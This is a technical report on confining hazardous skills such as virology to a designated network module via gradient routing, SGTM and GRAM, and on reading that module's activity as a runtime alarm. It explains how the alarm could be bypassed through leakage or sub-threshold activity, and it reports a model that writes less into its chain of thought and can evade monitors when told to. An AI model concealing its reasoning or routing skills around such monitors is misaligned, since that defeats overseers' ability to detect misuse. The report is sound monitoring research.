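# Using the activity of a designated capability module as a runtime alarm for hazardous skills

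## What the alarm is meant to detect

Some training methods confine a chosen skill, such as virology or offensive cybersecurity, to a marked part of a neural network, called the designated module. Researchers developing these methods mostly intend to delete the module after training to remove the skill. They can also leave it in place and use it as a sensor. While the model answers users, a program measures how much the module contributes to the computation, called the module activity. A rule called the tripwire raises an alarm when this activity passes a set level.

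### Three questions to one model

Suppose a company runs a general-purpose model with a designated module for virology. A vaccine researcher asks how mutations in a surface protein could weaken a vaccine's protection. A would-be attacker asks for help making a virus more dangerous. A third user asks how long to braise a shoulder of lamb.

The alarm should go off for both the researcher and the attacker, but not for the cook. It is working as intended when it goes off on the vaccine question. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* notes that the virology knowledge that helps a researcher create a vaccine can also help a malicious actor design a deadly pathogen. A module that holds this knowledge may be equally active in both conversations.

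The alarm detects any use of the hazardous skill, legitimate or not. Whether that use is misuse, meaning use for harm, depends on who is asking, what permission they have, and what they will do with the answer. These facts lie outside the module, so the operator has to supply them after the alarm. The operator may only need to log the event if the account belongs to a vetted biosecurity laboratory, but may need to refuse the request or send it to a human reviewer if the account is anonymous.

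The meaning of a reading also depends on context. Heavy activity in a virology module is routine when the model is used in a vaccine laboratory, but the same activity while the model plans a dinner menu would be very strange, and worth investigating even if the written answer seemed harmless. Watts and Sokol (2026), in *Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world*, make a similar point about tasks that do not obviously need a dangerous specialism.

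Refused requests are one difficult case. The model has to process an attacker's question before it can refuse, and the virology module probably takes part in that. High activity could therefore mean that the model understood a virology question without helping anyone. Whether an operator should count this as skill use depends partly on whether the alarm measures the module's activity on the question or on the answer.

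### How a language model computes and learns

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, passes the list through a stack of layers, and uses the result to predict the next token. It produces a long answer by repeating this process many times. The small models trained in *Mixture of Wide Experts* (Mankash, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) have 19 layers and use 768 numbers for each token. Frontier models have the same general design but are far larger.

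Inside a layer, a mechanism called attention carries information from earlier tokens to the current one. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward network) then processes each token separately. If x is the list of numbers that enters the MLP and y is what the MLP computes from it, the layer passes on x + y. The MLP consists of neurons, each of which computes a single number from x, multiplies a fixed list of numbers by it, and adds the result to y. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) placed its language-model modules among MLP neurons, partly because earlier research had found evidence that models hold factual information there.

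A model's activations are the numbers it computes as it runs, and they change with every input. Its weights, or parameters, determine how the model computes each set of activations from the previous one, and they normally stay fixed once training ends. A designated module is a set of weights chosen before or during training. The alarm monitors the module's activity, which is measured from the activations those weights produce.

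During training, a program compares the model's prediction with the token that came next and expresses the error as one number, the loss. It then computes the gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. Gradient routing changes this step by restricting which weights can learn from each type of data. *Gradient Routing* (Turner, 2024), a short talk with the same title as the paper, uses knowledge of trees as its example. On tokens such as "tree" or "forest", the program blocks the gradient to unrelated neurons in the chosen layers, so only the designated neurons there learn from those tokens.

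Many models replace the single MLP in a layer with a collection of smaller networks called experts. In such a mixture-of-experts model, a router scores all the experts for the current token and keeps the k highest scores. It converts these scores into weights that add up to one, and the layer's output is the weighted sum of the selected experts' outputs. In the standard mixture-of-experts model that Mankash and colleagues trained for comparison, the router picks 38 of 768 experts per token. Experts that aren't selected do not run, so the router's choices record which parts of the model were used. In ordinary training, experts develop specialties that nobody assigned (emergent specialization), whereas the developer chooses the subject of a designated expert.

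This report often refers to ablation and probes, two tools for examining a finished model. Ablation means switching off or deleting part of the network. Here that part is the designated module, and what remains is the ablated model. If the ablated model can no longer do virology, the skill depended on the module. A probe is a small classifier trained on the model's activations to detect a topic, an intent or a behaviour. Developers can add a probe to an existing model and look for the skill anywhere in it, but they have to plan for a designated module during training.

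### The two requirements

Write a(x) for module activity on an input x and t for the threshold. The tripwire raises an alarm when a(x) is greater than t. For that to be a good alarm for virology, two things have to hold:

- Dependence: the model cannot exercise the skill without the module, and every exercise of it pushes a(x) above t.
- Quiet: on all other inputs, a(x) stays at or below t.

The alarm misses hazardous use when the skill does not depend on the module. The most direct cause is leakage, where training has stored part of the skill elsewhere in the network, so the model can use that part while the module does little. Bypass is the broader term for any use of the skill that keeps the module's activity below the threshold. If the module is not quiet on harmless input, the alarm goes off when it shouldn't, and an operator who gets enough false alarms will stop reading them.

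A module can meet either requirement without meeting the other. If it contributed heavily to every sentence, it would satisfy dependence but be useless as an alarm because it would always be active. A module that never became active would meet the requirement to stay quiet, but it could never signal a hazardous skill.

Most of the existing evidence comes from ablation, which mainly tests whether the model depends on the module. If the model fails at virology once the module is ablated, then the intact model needed some contribution from the module to succeed. But that contribution may have been too small to cross an alarm threshold set high enough that the cook's question doesn't trigger it.

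The alarm needs a module that has little activity on ordinary text, and an experiment by Cloud and colleagues shows that a designated module may not meet this requirement. They trained a model of 0.7 billion parameters with a designated region for virology, then ablated the region. Loss rose by 1.69 on a set of virology texts and by 1.94 on general web text. The region must have been active on general web text too, because ablating an inactive region would not have changed the loss. This is unsurprising, since the training rule restricted which parts of the network 20 virology-related tokens could update, but let all other tokens update everything, including the designated neurons. A short round of further training after the ablation repaired most of the damage on web text. That helps when the goal is to remove the skill, but not when the module has to stay in place as an alarm.

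Later results look more encouraging on this count. Anthropic and the research company AE Studio developed a method called GRAM, which gives each hazardous subject its own group of extra neurons, and Anthropic reports that deleting a group did not degrade general performance. However, this only compares the model's predictions with and without the group. A model can learn to perform well without a module that is still fairly active on ordinary text whenever it is present. Only measuring the module's activity on ordinary text directly would show whether it stays inactive there.

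Developers also have to decide what counts as "all other inputs". The 20 tokens in the 2024 experiment included "DNA", "bacteria" and "cell" alongside "virus" and "vaccine". A cook asking how to keep raw chicken from spreading bacteria, or a school pupil revising cell biology, would use some of the same words. Cloud and colleagues call capabilities entangled when what a network learns for one task overlaps with what it needs for another. Their example is that much of the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon is ordinary biology. Where entanglement is strong, developers may have to choose between a module that is active on many harmless biology questions and one too narrow to hold the whole skill.

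### From removal to monitoring

Cloud and colleagues briefly suggest monitoring a designated module in their 2024 gradient routing paper, but they ran no experiment on it. In the discussion section, they suggest that strong activation of a localized module could reveal when a model is using a given capability. An appendix returns to the idea in a few lines about access control, meaning rules on which users may draw on a sensitive capability. They present the idea as an alternative to deleting a skill that is too entangled to remove easily or too valuable to lose. The developer might instead keep the skill and control its use.

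Later work focused almost entirely on removal. Turner spoke of deleting and steering. *Selective modularity*, a research agenda built on gradient routing, lists the benefits for which the original paper offered preliminary evidence: more transparent models, robust removal of skills and better use of scarce training labels. An alarm during deployment is not on the list. The GRAM experiments used four hazardous subjects, each with a group of neurons that can be present or absent, so one training run yields 16 versions of the model. The developer controls access by picking a version for each class of customer, which means deciding in advance who gets virology rather than waiting for the module to become active.

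The same preference shows in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026), which moves hazardous knowledge into chosen experts of a mixture-of-experts model. According to the paper, the router keeps sending tokens about the hazardous subject to those experts during later training, so new hazardous knowledge collects there too. A monitor could in principle read this routing, but the paper instead uses it to keep the knowledge in one place, so that the developer can remove those experts from the public release and reserve the full model for authorized users.

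Part of the reason may be that removal is easier to check than an alarm. *Selective modularity* emphasizes properties that developers can verify before they deploy a model, and they can test removal by trying hard to bring the skill back in the ablated model, which researchers call elicitation. An alarm has to work on inputs that nobody has seen yet, possibly from people who are trying to defeat it.

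The November 2026 proposal by Watts and Sokol, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, instead makes monitoring the main purpose of confining skills to modules and treats removal as a side benefit.

### Why monitoring came to the fore in 2026

The motivation for the alarm came from a different monitoring method. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and AI companies use other models to check these steps for signs of bad behaviour. This works to the extent that the written steps contain evidence of that behaviour.

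OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and its *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to put incriminating information there. OpenAI concluded that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability. It attributes most of the drop, in tests without any pressure to evade monitoring, to shorter chains that leave out information the monitor needs. Without written reasoning, Astra can also do considerably more than earlier models could.

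OpenAI's finding that Astra could evade monitors rests largely on tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade them. The gap between the two models narrows when Astra writes longer chains, and OpenAI also found Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. Still, a monitor cannot read steps that a model never writes down. OpenAI says it is investigating alternatives, including methods based on activations. These could include probes or designated modules, but OpenAI does not single out modules.

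Module activity is attractive as a signal because it comes from the computation itself and exists whether or not the model writes anything. Watts and Sokol want a signal that a model cannot easily mask without losing much of the skill, and that is cheap enough to leave on all the time. They cite cases in which chain-of-thought monitoring adds about 20% to the cost of running a model. Reading a router's choices should add much less. The claim that a model would find the signal hard to mask is a prediction, and its truth depends on whether the dependence requirement is met.

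Nobody appears to have trained a module to hold a hazardous skill and then measured how well its activity works as an alarm. Searches of the literature up to November 2026 found no published experiment of this kind. Watts and Sokol put it first on their list of future work. They would train a small modular model from scratch on synthetic tasks, suppress its chain of thought, and check whether a monitor of module activity catches more uses of the skill than a monitor of the output alone, at a tolerable rate of false alarms. They expect it to succeed under at least some set-ups.

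The nearest published result comes from Mankash and colleagues, who used a model in which each expert writes to its own fixed place in a layer's output. A detector reads 15 of these output values to flag hazardous requests, and when it fires, a program adds a stored pattern that pushes the model towards refusing. In a test on 100 hazardous and 100 benign requests, the model began a refusal for 99 of the hazardous ones and nine of the benign ones. The same approach on an ordinary model produced refusals for two hazardous requests and no benign ones. These figures measure detection and steering together, not the detector's own accuracy. Training had not assigned any of the 15 values to a hazardous skill. The detector also differs from the proposed alarm in that it targets hazardous requests, which is closer to detecting misuse, so it should not fire on a question from the vaccine researcher.

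## Training a module to hold the skill

Ordinary training leaves a skill wherever it happens to settle in the network. To confine virology to a module, a developer has to control which weights learn from virology text. The published methods do this in roughly five steps:

1. Choose the skill and fix its boundary, such as virology alone or all of biology.
2. Label the training data. A label can apply to a single token, a document, or a whole source such as an archive of journal articles.
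3. Set the module aside, either by adding new neurons to the model or by reserving some that it already has.
4. Mask the gradients, so that virology text updates the module and leaves some or all of the other weights alone.
5. Train part of the time with the module switched off, so that the rest of the model learns to handle general text without it.

The 2024 virology experiment had no fifth step, which probably contributed to the model's large drop in performance on general web text when Cloud and colleagues ablated the region.

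### Blocking the gradient

Gradient routing, the origin of the later methods, carries out the fourth step with a mask on each activation:

x = m · act + (1 − m) · detach(act)

Here act is a neuron's activation and m is the mask, usually 1 or 0. The function detach returns its input unchanged but makes the program treat it as a constant, so no gradient passes through it. The two terms add up to act whatever the mask is, so the mask doesn't change the model's prediction. When the model learns, the gradient reaching the neuron is multiplied by m.

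A simple example is a layer with one general neuron and one neuron designated for virology. Each neuron multiplies the input by its own weight, and the layer adds the results. With an input of 2 and weights of 0.5 and 1.5, the activations are 1 and 3, so the output is 4. If the correct output is 5 and the loss is half the squared error, the loss is 0.5. The gradient for each weight is the error (−1) times the input (2), or −2. At a learning rate of 0.1, one step of ordinary training raises both weights by 0.2, and the output for the same input rises to 4.8.

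Now suppose the input is a virology token, with a mask of 0 for the general neuron and 1 for the designated one. The activations, the output and the loss are the same as before. But the gradient for the general weight is zero, so that weight stays at 0.5 while the designated weight rises to 1.7. The output rises to 4.4, and ablating the designated neuron would remove the whole improvement.

For the fifth step, suppose the same input comes from general text, the weights are back at 0.5 and 1.5, and the program switches the designated neuron off. The output is now 1, the error is −4, and the general weight rises to 1.3. Repeated updates take it to 2.5, where the general neuron gives the right answer alone. The designated weight never changes, because a neuron that is off cannot affect the loss. If the developer then switches the designated neuron back on, the output jumps to 8. The model no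 longer needs the module for this input, but the module is exactly as active on it as it was at the start. This matters only if the developer plans to monitor the module rather than delete it.

### Expand, route, ablate

Cloud and colleagues used the masking rule in a procedure they call Expand, Route, Ablate. They first add randomly initialized neurons to chosen layers, then train the whole model from scratch. During training, they lower the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers on selected tokens in the labelled texts. They sometimes set it below zero to push those neurons away from learning those tokens. Finally, they delete the added neurons and briefly train the remaining model on general text.

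Their first language-model test of Expand, Route, Ablate used a 28-million-parameter model and a collection of simple children's stories. The subject to remove was forests, and any story containing "tree", "forest" or "woodland" counted as a forest story. These stories made up a fifth of the data. The test mainly compared the procedure with data filtering, which discards the labelled stories and trains a new model on the rest. When every forest story was labelled, the removal achieved by filtering was the hardest to reverse. When some labels were missing, the procedure removed more than filtering did, even after retraining on 64 forest stories. However, it made the model worse at predicting all the other stories, and this effect grew with the amount of data routed to the new neurons.

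The much larger virology model had 80 designated neurons in each of its first eight layers. Cloud and colleagues ablated these neurons, repaired the model with 32 steps of training on web text, and then tried to restore the skill with 20 steps of training on two virology texts. At its lowest, the loss on virology was still 0.18 above its original level, compared with 0.03 for web text. Excluding the 20 routed tokens lowered the virology figure only to 0.17, so the model had lost more than the ability to predict those words. The virology loss had risen by 1.69 immediately after ablation, so most of that rise was either general damage or knowledge that a few steps of training could restore.

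### Masking weights instead of activations

The stop-gradient rule still lets a virology token change a general weight. In a real MLP, each activation is multiplied by an outgoing weight before it reaches the layer's output, and the gradient for that weight is the activation times the error. In the two-neuron example, the general neuron's outgoing weight therefore has a gradient of 1 times −1 on the virology token, whatever the mask is. The rule can also block too much, because stopping the gradient at one activation cuts off the learning signal to every earlier weight that acts through it.

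*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems with Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM). On text labelled as involving the skill, the program computes every gradient normally, then sets the gradients for the general weights to zero just before the update. It does this in every layer, and the module includes part of the attention mechanism as well as MLP neurons. On text confidently labelled "general", the program sets the module's weights to zero during prediction, which is the fifth step. All remaining text trains the whole model normally.

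Their most realistic test used a 254-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, where biology made up 3.7% of the tokens. The biology module contained one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 MLP neurons per layer. Wikipedia's topic classifier gave each article one label, so biology in articles on medicine or chemistry went unlabelled. Shilov and colleagues compared the ablated model with two models trained on filtered data. The weak filter removed the biology articles, and the strict filter also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. For any given loss on general knowledge, SGTM left the model with less biology knowledge than either filter.

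Localization weakened the model's other knowledge here too. After ablation, the SGTM model's general knowledge matched that of an ordinary model trained with about 5% less compute (the paper also gives 6%). On medicine, chemistry and the environment, the loss was equivalent to training with 38% less compute, compared with 7% for the weak filter and 67% for the strict one. Cloud and colleagues' version of gradient routing did much worse on the same task, finishing training with roughly the losses that the weakly filtered model had reached a fifth of the way through.

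Shilov and colleagues also tested whether the biology knowledge was gone or only suppressed. They retrained each model on an even mix of biology and other text until its biology loss matched that of an ordinary model. This took 92 million biology tokens for both SGTM and the strict filter, and 85 million for the weak filter. It took only 13 million for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, a method that corrupts a finished model's internal representations of a subject.

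All of these figures describe the model without its module. An alarm requires the module to stay in place, and there would be little reason to keep it unless the complete model was good at the skill. With the module on, the default version of SGTM was only as good at biology as an ordinary model trained with 85% less compute. A looser version had four times as many designated neurons and let biology text update the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens on entry) and the outgoing weights of the MLPs. This cut the compute penalty to 30% with the module on, while ablating the module still raised it to 88%. So the skill has to depend partly on parts of the model outside the module to be any good. A developer who wants both a capable model and a reliable alarm would probably have to accept some leakage.

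### One module for each subject

GRAM is short for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, add each subject's block of neurons to every MLP, so that the layer's output becomes

h_out = E_core(h_in) + m₁E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + …

where E_core is the general MLP, E₁ and E₂ are the blocks for two subjects, and each m is 1 if the developer has enabled that module and 0 otherwise. GRAM has no router, so an enabled virology module runs on every token, including the tokens of a recipe for lamb. Whether a module is on therefore carries no information about the text, and an alarm would have to measure how much the module adds to the output.

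Two settings control the training. On virology text, the general MLP and the virology module both run and the module always learns, but the general weights learn only on a chosen fraction of batches. On general text, the general weights always learn. On a chosen fraction of those batches, one randomly chosen module also runs and learns, so that the model performs well on general text whether or not a module is present.

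Roland and colleagues measure the results with what they call the compute ratio. They train an ordinary model on all the data, record its loss on each subject about 100 times during training, and fit a curve to those losses. To score another model on virology, they find the training step at which the ordinary model had the same virology loss and divide that step number by the total number of steps. If the ordinary model trained for 10,000 steps and an ablated model predicts virology papers as well as the ordinary one did at step 6,000, the ablated model's compute ratio is 0.6. The ratio is not the share of virology questions a model answers correctly. Even a model that has never seen a virology paper can score well above zero, because much of any paper is ordinary English.

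In a small-scale test, the researchers trained a 26-million-parameter model on two million children's stories covering 48 topics, four of which had modules. They compared GRAM with data filtering and two methods that need less compute. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) trains a small set of added weights for each topic on top of a frozen model that has seen only general data. MaxEnt retrains a finished model to make its predictions on a topic as uncertain as possible.

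| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Topics removed, then retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM scores close to filtering in every column. A removed topic still scores 0.77 because stories about aliens share so much with other stories. In one example, a boy named Samuel wakes before dawn to a strange whirring sound, and the model with its alien module on continues with a small glowing alien in the yard. When the module is ablated, the story is still fluent and strange, but Samuel sees tiny robots working in the fields instead of an alien.

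On the children's stories, freezing the general weights confines the skill better but makes the model worse at everything, including the skill itself. When Roland and colleagues froze these weights on every batch from the four topics, the compute ratio was 0.90 on general stories, 0.88 on topics kept and 0.69 on topics removed. When they never froze them, the ratios were 0.97, 1.04 and 0.89. Shilov and colleagues found the same trade-off with the module on.

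For the main experiment, Roland and colleagues trained a model with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and general scientific papers. Four specialist domains each added about 40 million tokens, or 0.25% of the data. The virology text came from an archive of life-science papers, the cybersecurity text from computer-science preprints, and the nuclear physics text from preprints and a US Department of Energy repository. The fourth domain was the programming language Lisp, which is harmless but can stand in for a company's private codebase. The modules were a tenth as wide as the general MLP. The team froze the general weights on half of the specialist batches and sampled the specialist data at three times its natural rate (four times for Lisp).

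Averaged over five configurations, GRAM roughly matched data filtering on general text, on the domains kept and on the domains removed. GRAM produced all five from one training run, while filtering needed a separate run for each. LoRA did about as well as GRAM, though Roland and colleagues note that LoRA is suited to a small amount of specialist data seen only once, as in this test. In a separate test at 100 million parameters, they built GRAM's modules out of LoRA-style weights and the results hardly changed, so the training procedure seems to matter more than the type of weights in the module.

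Roland and colleagues imitated a malicious user by training each ablated model on 512 passages from every removed domain, about half a million tokens per domain, for up to 200 passes, and kept the best result. GRAM resisted this about as well as filtering, while MaxEnt lost most of its effect. Half a million tokens is a small amount of data, and they expect more to recover part of the skill even from a filtered model.

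Enabling several modules at once matters more for monitoring than for removal, because a monitored model with full capabilities would run with all of them on. GRAM's virology score was the same whether the virology module ran alone or with the other three, even though training had never enabled all four on labelled data. With LoRA, running all four adapters together made every category worse. Roland and colleagues have no clear explanation for the difference. In the experiments on children's stories, they also raised the number of modules from 4 to 20. The general score stayed near 0.88, while the score on removed topics rose somewhat but stayed between 0.65 and 0.74.

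GRAM's results also stayed close to those of data filtering at seven model sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The larger the ablated models were, the further they fell behind ordinary models of the same size on the removed domains. Roland and colleagues suspect that small models gain mostly from general language patterns, which ablation doesn't remove, whereas more of a large model's gain comes from the specialist data. In their blog post, however, they point out that larger ablated models are still better at the removed domains than smaller ones in absolute terms. They trained only one model per method at 2 billion and 5 billion parameters.

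Nobody has shown what happens to a GRAM module during the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Roland and colleagues say this training could strengthen or erode the separation. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production model and isn't sure it ever will.

### Text that nobody labelled

All of these methods depend on labels, and good labels are hard to get for billions of documents. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier that catches 98% of hazardous biology documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. Using it as a filter would discard more than 8% of the training data. If it were used to label training data for an alarm instead, the harmless documents it flags would train the module, which would then probably be active on similar documents later. The hazardous documents it misses would train the general weights, so the alarm would not detect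 that part of the skill.

Researchers hope that the second kind of error partly corrects itself through an effect that Cloud and colleagues proposed and called absorption. Training on labelled virology text builds useful virology features in the module. The module also runs on unlabelled virology text, where these features help predict the text and keep the prediction error low. With little error left to correct, training does little to build the same features in the general weights. Most of what the model does learn from the unlabelled text goes into the module.

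The best measurement of this comes from a second SGTM experiment, which trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish. The module was for Spanish, and Shilov and colleagues hid the labels on some of the Spanish stories. With a fifth of them unlabelled, the general weights could learn from 144 million tokens of Spanish. After ablation, the model performed about as well in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the 144 million. By this ratio, leakage stayed at or below 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and it was lower in larger models across a range of 8 million to 64 million parameters.

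GRAM gave a similar result on specialist data. Roland and colleagues trained a 400-million-parameter model with half of all the labels hidden, and let every module run and learn on unlabelled text. After ablation, the model scored 0.60 on the removed domains. Filtering and LoRA, which had to treat unlabelled text as general, both scored 0.85. GRAM's general score was 0.96, slightly lower than filtering's 0.99.

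Absorption would explain these results, but the evidence for the mechanism is less complete than the evidence for the effect. Shilov and colleagues measured how strongly new text would change each part of a bilingual model trained with perfect labels. Spanish text produced much larger updates in the module than English text did, as expected if absorption occurs. But in the general weights, the two languages produced updates of similar size, with those from English only slightly larger. It is therefore unclear why the general weights learned so little Spanish. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size. Roland and colleagues say they do not know whether the absorption account would survive direct investigation.

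Absorption also seems to depend on the module running alongside the general weights. Cloud and colleagues compared their method with DEMix, which sends each type of text through its own expert. Ablating DEMix's forest expert failed to remove the model's knowledge of the subject unless every forest story was labelled. The general expert had learned from the unlabelled stories without the forest expert running alongside it.

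Real labelling errors are another difficulty. In both the Spanish and the half-labelled GRAM experiments, researchers hid labels at random, so the labelled text was a fair sample of the unlabelled text. A real classifier is more likely to miss whole types of document, such as forum posts in slang or protocols that never name the virus. A few results bear on this problem. The Wikipedia classifier made its own mistakes, and the virology experiment labelled only 20 words yet affected others. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) found that applying gradient routing to the cases a monitor flagged also suppressed kinds of case it always missed. They used models of up to 8 billion parameters in reinforcement learning and 32 billion in fine-tuning. Cloud is an author of all four papers, so this evidence comes from connected researchers.

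Absorption could both help and hurt an alarm. It would reduce leakage by drawing stray virology into the module, but it might also draw in related, harmless topics. In another experiment, Cloud and colleagues routed the word "California" to a single number in a model's activations. After training, the words most closely aligned with that number included Oregon, Colorado, Texas and Florida, none of which they had routed. This is weak evidence for absorption, because related words tend to have similar representations in any language model. Still, a virology module that picked up related topics in the same way could raise false alarms on ordinary biology.

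### Training for removal and training for monitoring

These methods succeed when, with the module off, the model performs well on general text and badly on the hazardous subject. An alarm also requires the module to stay inactive on harmless text, which these methods reward only indirectly, if at all.

SGTM does the least to train the module to be quiet on general text. The module is off for text confidently labeled "general" and gets no gradient from it, so it doesn't learn to be quiet there. In the Wikipedia run, only 10% of the non-biology text had that label, and on the other 90% the module was on and free to learn whatever helped. The bilingual model provides some indirect evidence of quietness, since English text produced only weak updates in the Spanish module. A weight's update depends partly on how active its neuron is, so a quiet module would show weak updates, but so would a strongly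 active module with little error to correct.

GRAM comes closer, because it sometimes enables a random module on general text. Roland and colleagues varied how often this happened in the children's stories. When it never happened, the general score was 0.98 with every module off and 0.87 with one module on. A module that never trained on general text was evidently still active on it, strongly enough to make the predictions worse. When they enabled a module on 40% to 80% of general batches, both scores were about 0.93. When they did so on every batch, the general weights came to depend on the module, and the score with the modules off fell to 0.79.

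The two-neuron example behaves similarly. If the designated neuron is always off during training on the general input, it stays as active on that input as it was before training. If it is on for some repetitions and off for others, the output is correct in both cases only when the general neuron's weight is 2.5 and the designated neuron's is 0, so the designated neuron is inactive on this input. If it is always on, any two weights that add up to 2.5 give the right answer.

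In a very simple network, a mixture of the two conditions does push a module towards low activity. A real module can instead write values that later layers ignore, or its contributions in different layers can cancel out. It can also learn to help a little with general text, and it trains on a lot of it. In the 800-million-parameter run, Roland and colleagues enabled one of the four modules at random on 20% of general batches, so the virology module trained on about 5% of the general text. That is roughly 800 million tokens, compared with 40 million tokens of virology, or 120 million counting repeats.

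One result suggests that a module helps most on the words an alarm should respond to. Roland and colleagues took a sentence about dormant herpes infection and compared the loss on each word with the virology module on and off. Turning the module off raised the loss on words such as "latency" and "viral" and hardly changed it on grammatical words. However, they chose the sentences as illustrations, and they measured how much the module helped rather than how active it was.

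A developer could reward quiet directly by adding a penalty to the loss on general text:

loss = prediction loss + λ · a(x)

Here a(x) is the module's activity, as before, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Cloud and colleagues used a similar method in a small experiment with handwritten digits. Their network compressed each picture into 32 numbers and then rebuilt it. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of the 32 numbers and 5 to 9 to the other, and penalized the total size of all 32. They then trained a separate decoder on the half meant for 5 to 9. It rebuilt those digits but produced almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4, so that half carried very little information about the digits assigned to the other. This separation is close to what an alarm needs, though the network was tiny and the two groups of digits came with perfect labels.

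In a language model, the penalty would probably widen the gap between the module's activity on a recipe and on a virology question, and it would take little extra compute because the modules are small. The penalty could also undo some of the localization. General text contains plenty of biology, and the penalty would apply whenever the module helped with it. The model could avoid the penalty by learning that biology in its general weights, where it might support hazardous work without triggering the alarm. The same would happen with virology documents that the labels had missed. Absorption relies on the module being active on those documents, so a strong penalty would weaken absorption, which is what makes imperfect labels tolerable.

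Training might also reduce the penalty without changing the model much. If a(x) measured only the neurons' activations, training could shrink them and enlarge the outgoing weights to compensate. Measuring what the module adds to the layer's output prevents this, although later layers could still learn to amplify a small signal. A milder penalty, λ · max(0, a(x) − t), would apply only to activity above the alarm threshold t, so the module could still contribute a little when the model handles ordinary biology.

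Experiments are needed to determine how much skill and localization would be lost at a given λ, and the first ones would take fairly little compute. Roland and colleagues ran their sweeps on the 26-million-parameter story model, with three training runs per setting. The same sweep over λ, recording both the compute ratios and the module's activity on general stories, would show whether that activity can be made low before the skill starts to move outside the module.

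## Testing whether the skill depends on the module

Under certain conditions, an ablation test gives an upper bound on how much of the hazardous skill anyone could get from the full model without triggering the alarm.

### The silent-module argument

If the virology module adds zero at every layer while the complete model reads a question and writes its answer, the complete model writes what the ablated model would have written, apart from any randomness in choosing tokens. The first layer passes on the same numbers it would without the module, so the second layer receives the same input as in the ablated model. The same holds for every later layer, so both models make the same prediction for the next token, and for each token after that.

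So if the module is inactive, no prompt can get more virology out of the complete model than it would out of the ablated one. The best performance testers can get from the ablated model is therefore an upper limit on the skill available without module activity.

Take a virology test with four options per question, where guessing scores 25%. The complete model scores 80%, and the ablated model scores 45% after testers have tried hard to bring the skill back. The share of the above-chance skill that is available without the module is

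(45 − 25) / (80 − 25) = 20 / 55 ≈ 36%

If the testers had skipped the elicitation and the ablated model had scored 30%, the same calculation would have given 9%, and the developer would have trusted the alarm far too much.

The 36% measures how much skill could go undetected by the alarm, which may be much more than usually does. The module will probably be active on an ordinary virology question whether or not the model needs it, so the alarm can go off even on questions that the ablated model would have answered correctly. The leaked skill becomes a problem when something keeps the module inactive.

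An operator can rely on the ceiling only if the module is inactive on both the question and the answer, so monitoring the answer alone is not enough. If the module is active on the question, it can supply virology that the model later uses through attention, even when the module is inactive during the answer. In SGTM the module also includes attention heads, the parallel units that make up the attention mechanism, so the monitor has to cover those too.

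The main published tests of these modules in language models do not give scores of this kind. Anthropic notes that the GRAM evaluations measure how well the model predicts text, not how well it performs real tasks. The compute ratio also has no chance level to subtract. The nearest substitute is the score of a model trained on filtered data, which shows how well a model can do with general knowledge alone. On the children's stories, GRAM scored about the same as the filtered model on the removed topics, so this measure showed no sign of leakage. But a model could predict virology papers rather poorly and still give useful answers to a few dangerous questions.

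### Activity below the threshold

The threshold t has to be above zero, or the cook's question would set off the alarm. A module can therefore contribute a little without setting it off, and an ordinary ablation test does not measure how much that small contribution helps with the hazardous skill. This limitation matters particularly for GRAM, where an enabled module runs on every token and its contribution will rarely be exactly zero.

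Roland and colleagues found that a weakened module still supplied part of its skill. In their 800-million-parameter model, they multiplied one module's output by a number between 0 and 1. As they raised this number, the compute ratio on the module's subject rose from near its ablated level to about 1, while the score on general text stayed flat. A user can't set this number, but a prompt that happened to leave the module only slightly active might have a similar effect.

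Testers could cover this range by capping the module instead of switching it off. Whenever its activity would exceed t, the program scales its output down until the activity equals t. On any input where the activity never exceeds t, the cap does nothing, so the capped model computes exactly what the complete model computes. The silent-module argument therefore applies to the capped model too, and the capped model's best score is an upper limit on the score anyone can get from the complete model without raising the alarm.

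If the capped model in the example scored 58%, the share of the skill available below the threshold would be 33/55, or 60%, compared with 36% at zero activity. The developer would then want a lower threshold, which is practical only if the module's activity is low enough on ordinary text. The cap has to use the same measure of activity as the tripwire. For example, if the tripwire averages activity over a whole answer, a cap on each token would not reproduce the activity that can occur without triggering it.

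### How hard the testers try

The ceiling is reliable only if the testers elicit the skill from the ablated model as well as an attacker could. If the testers reach a score of 45% with that model but an attacker can reach 55%, the true share is 55%, not the 36% implied by the testers' score.

Roland and colleagues describe their elicitation as modelling a limited adversary. They used half a million tokens for each removed subject at every model size, while the original training data grew with the model. This was roughly a fifth of the original text on each subject for the smallest model, about 1.3% for the 800-million-parameter model, and about 0.2% for the largest. The larger models recovered less of the removed skill, relative to ordinary models of the same size. Roland and colleagues say they expected this because the attack was proportionally weaker for larger models.

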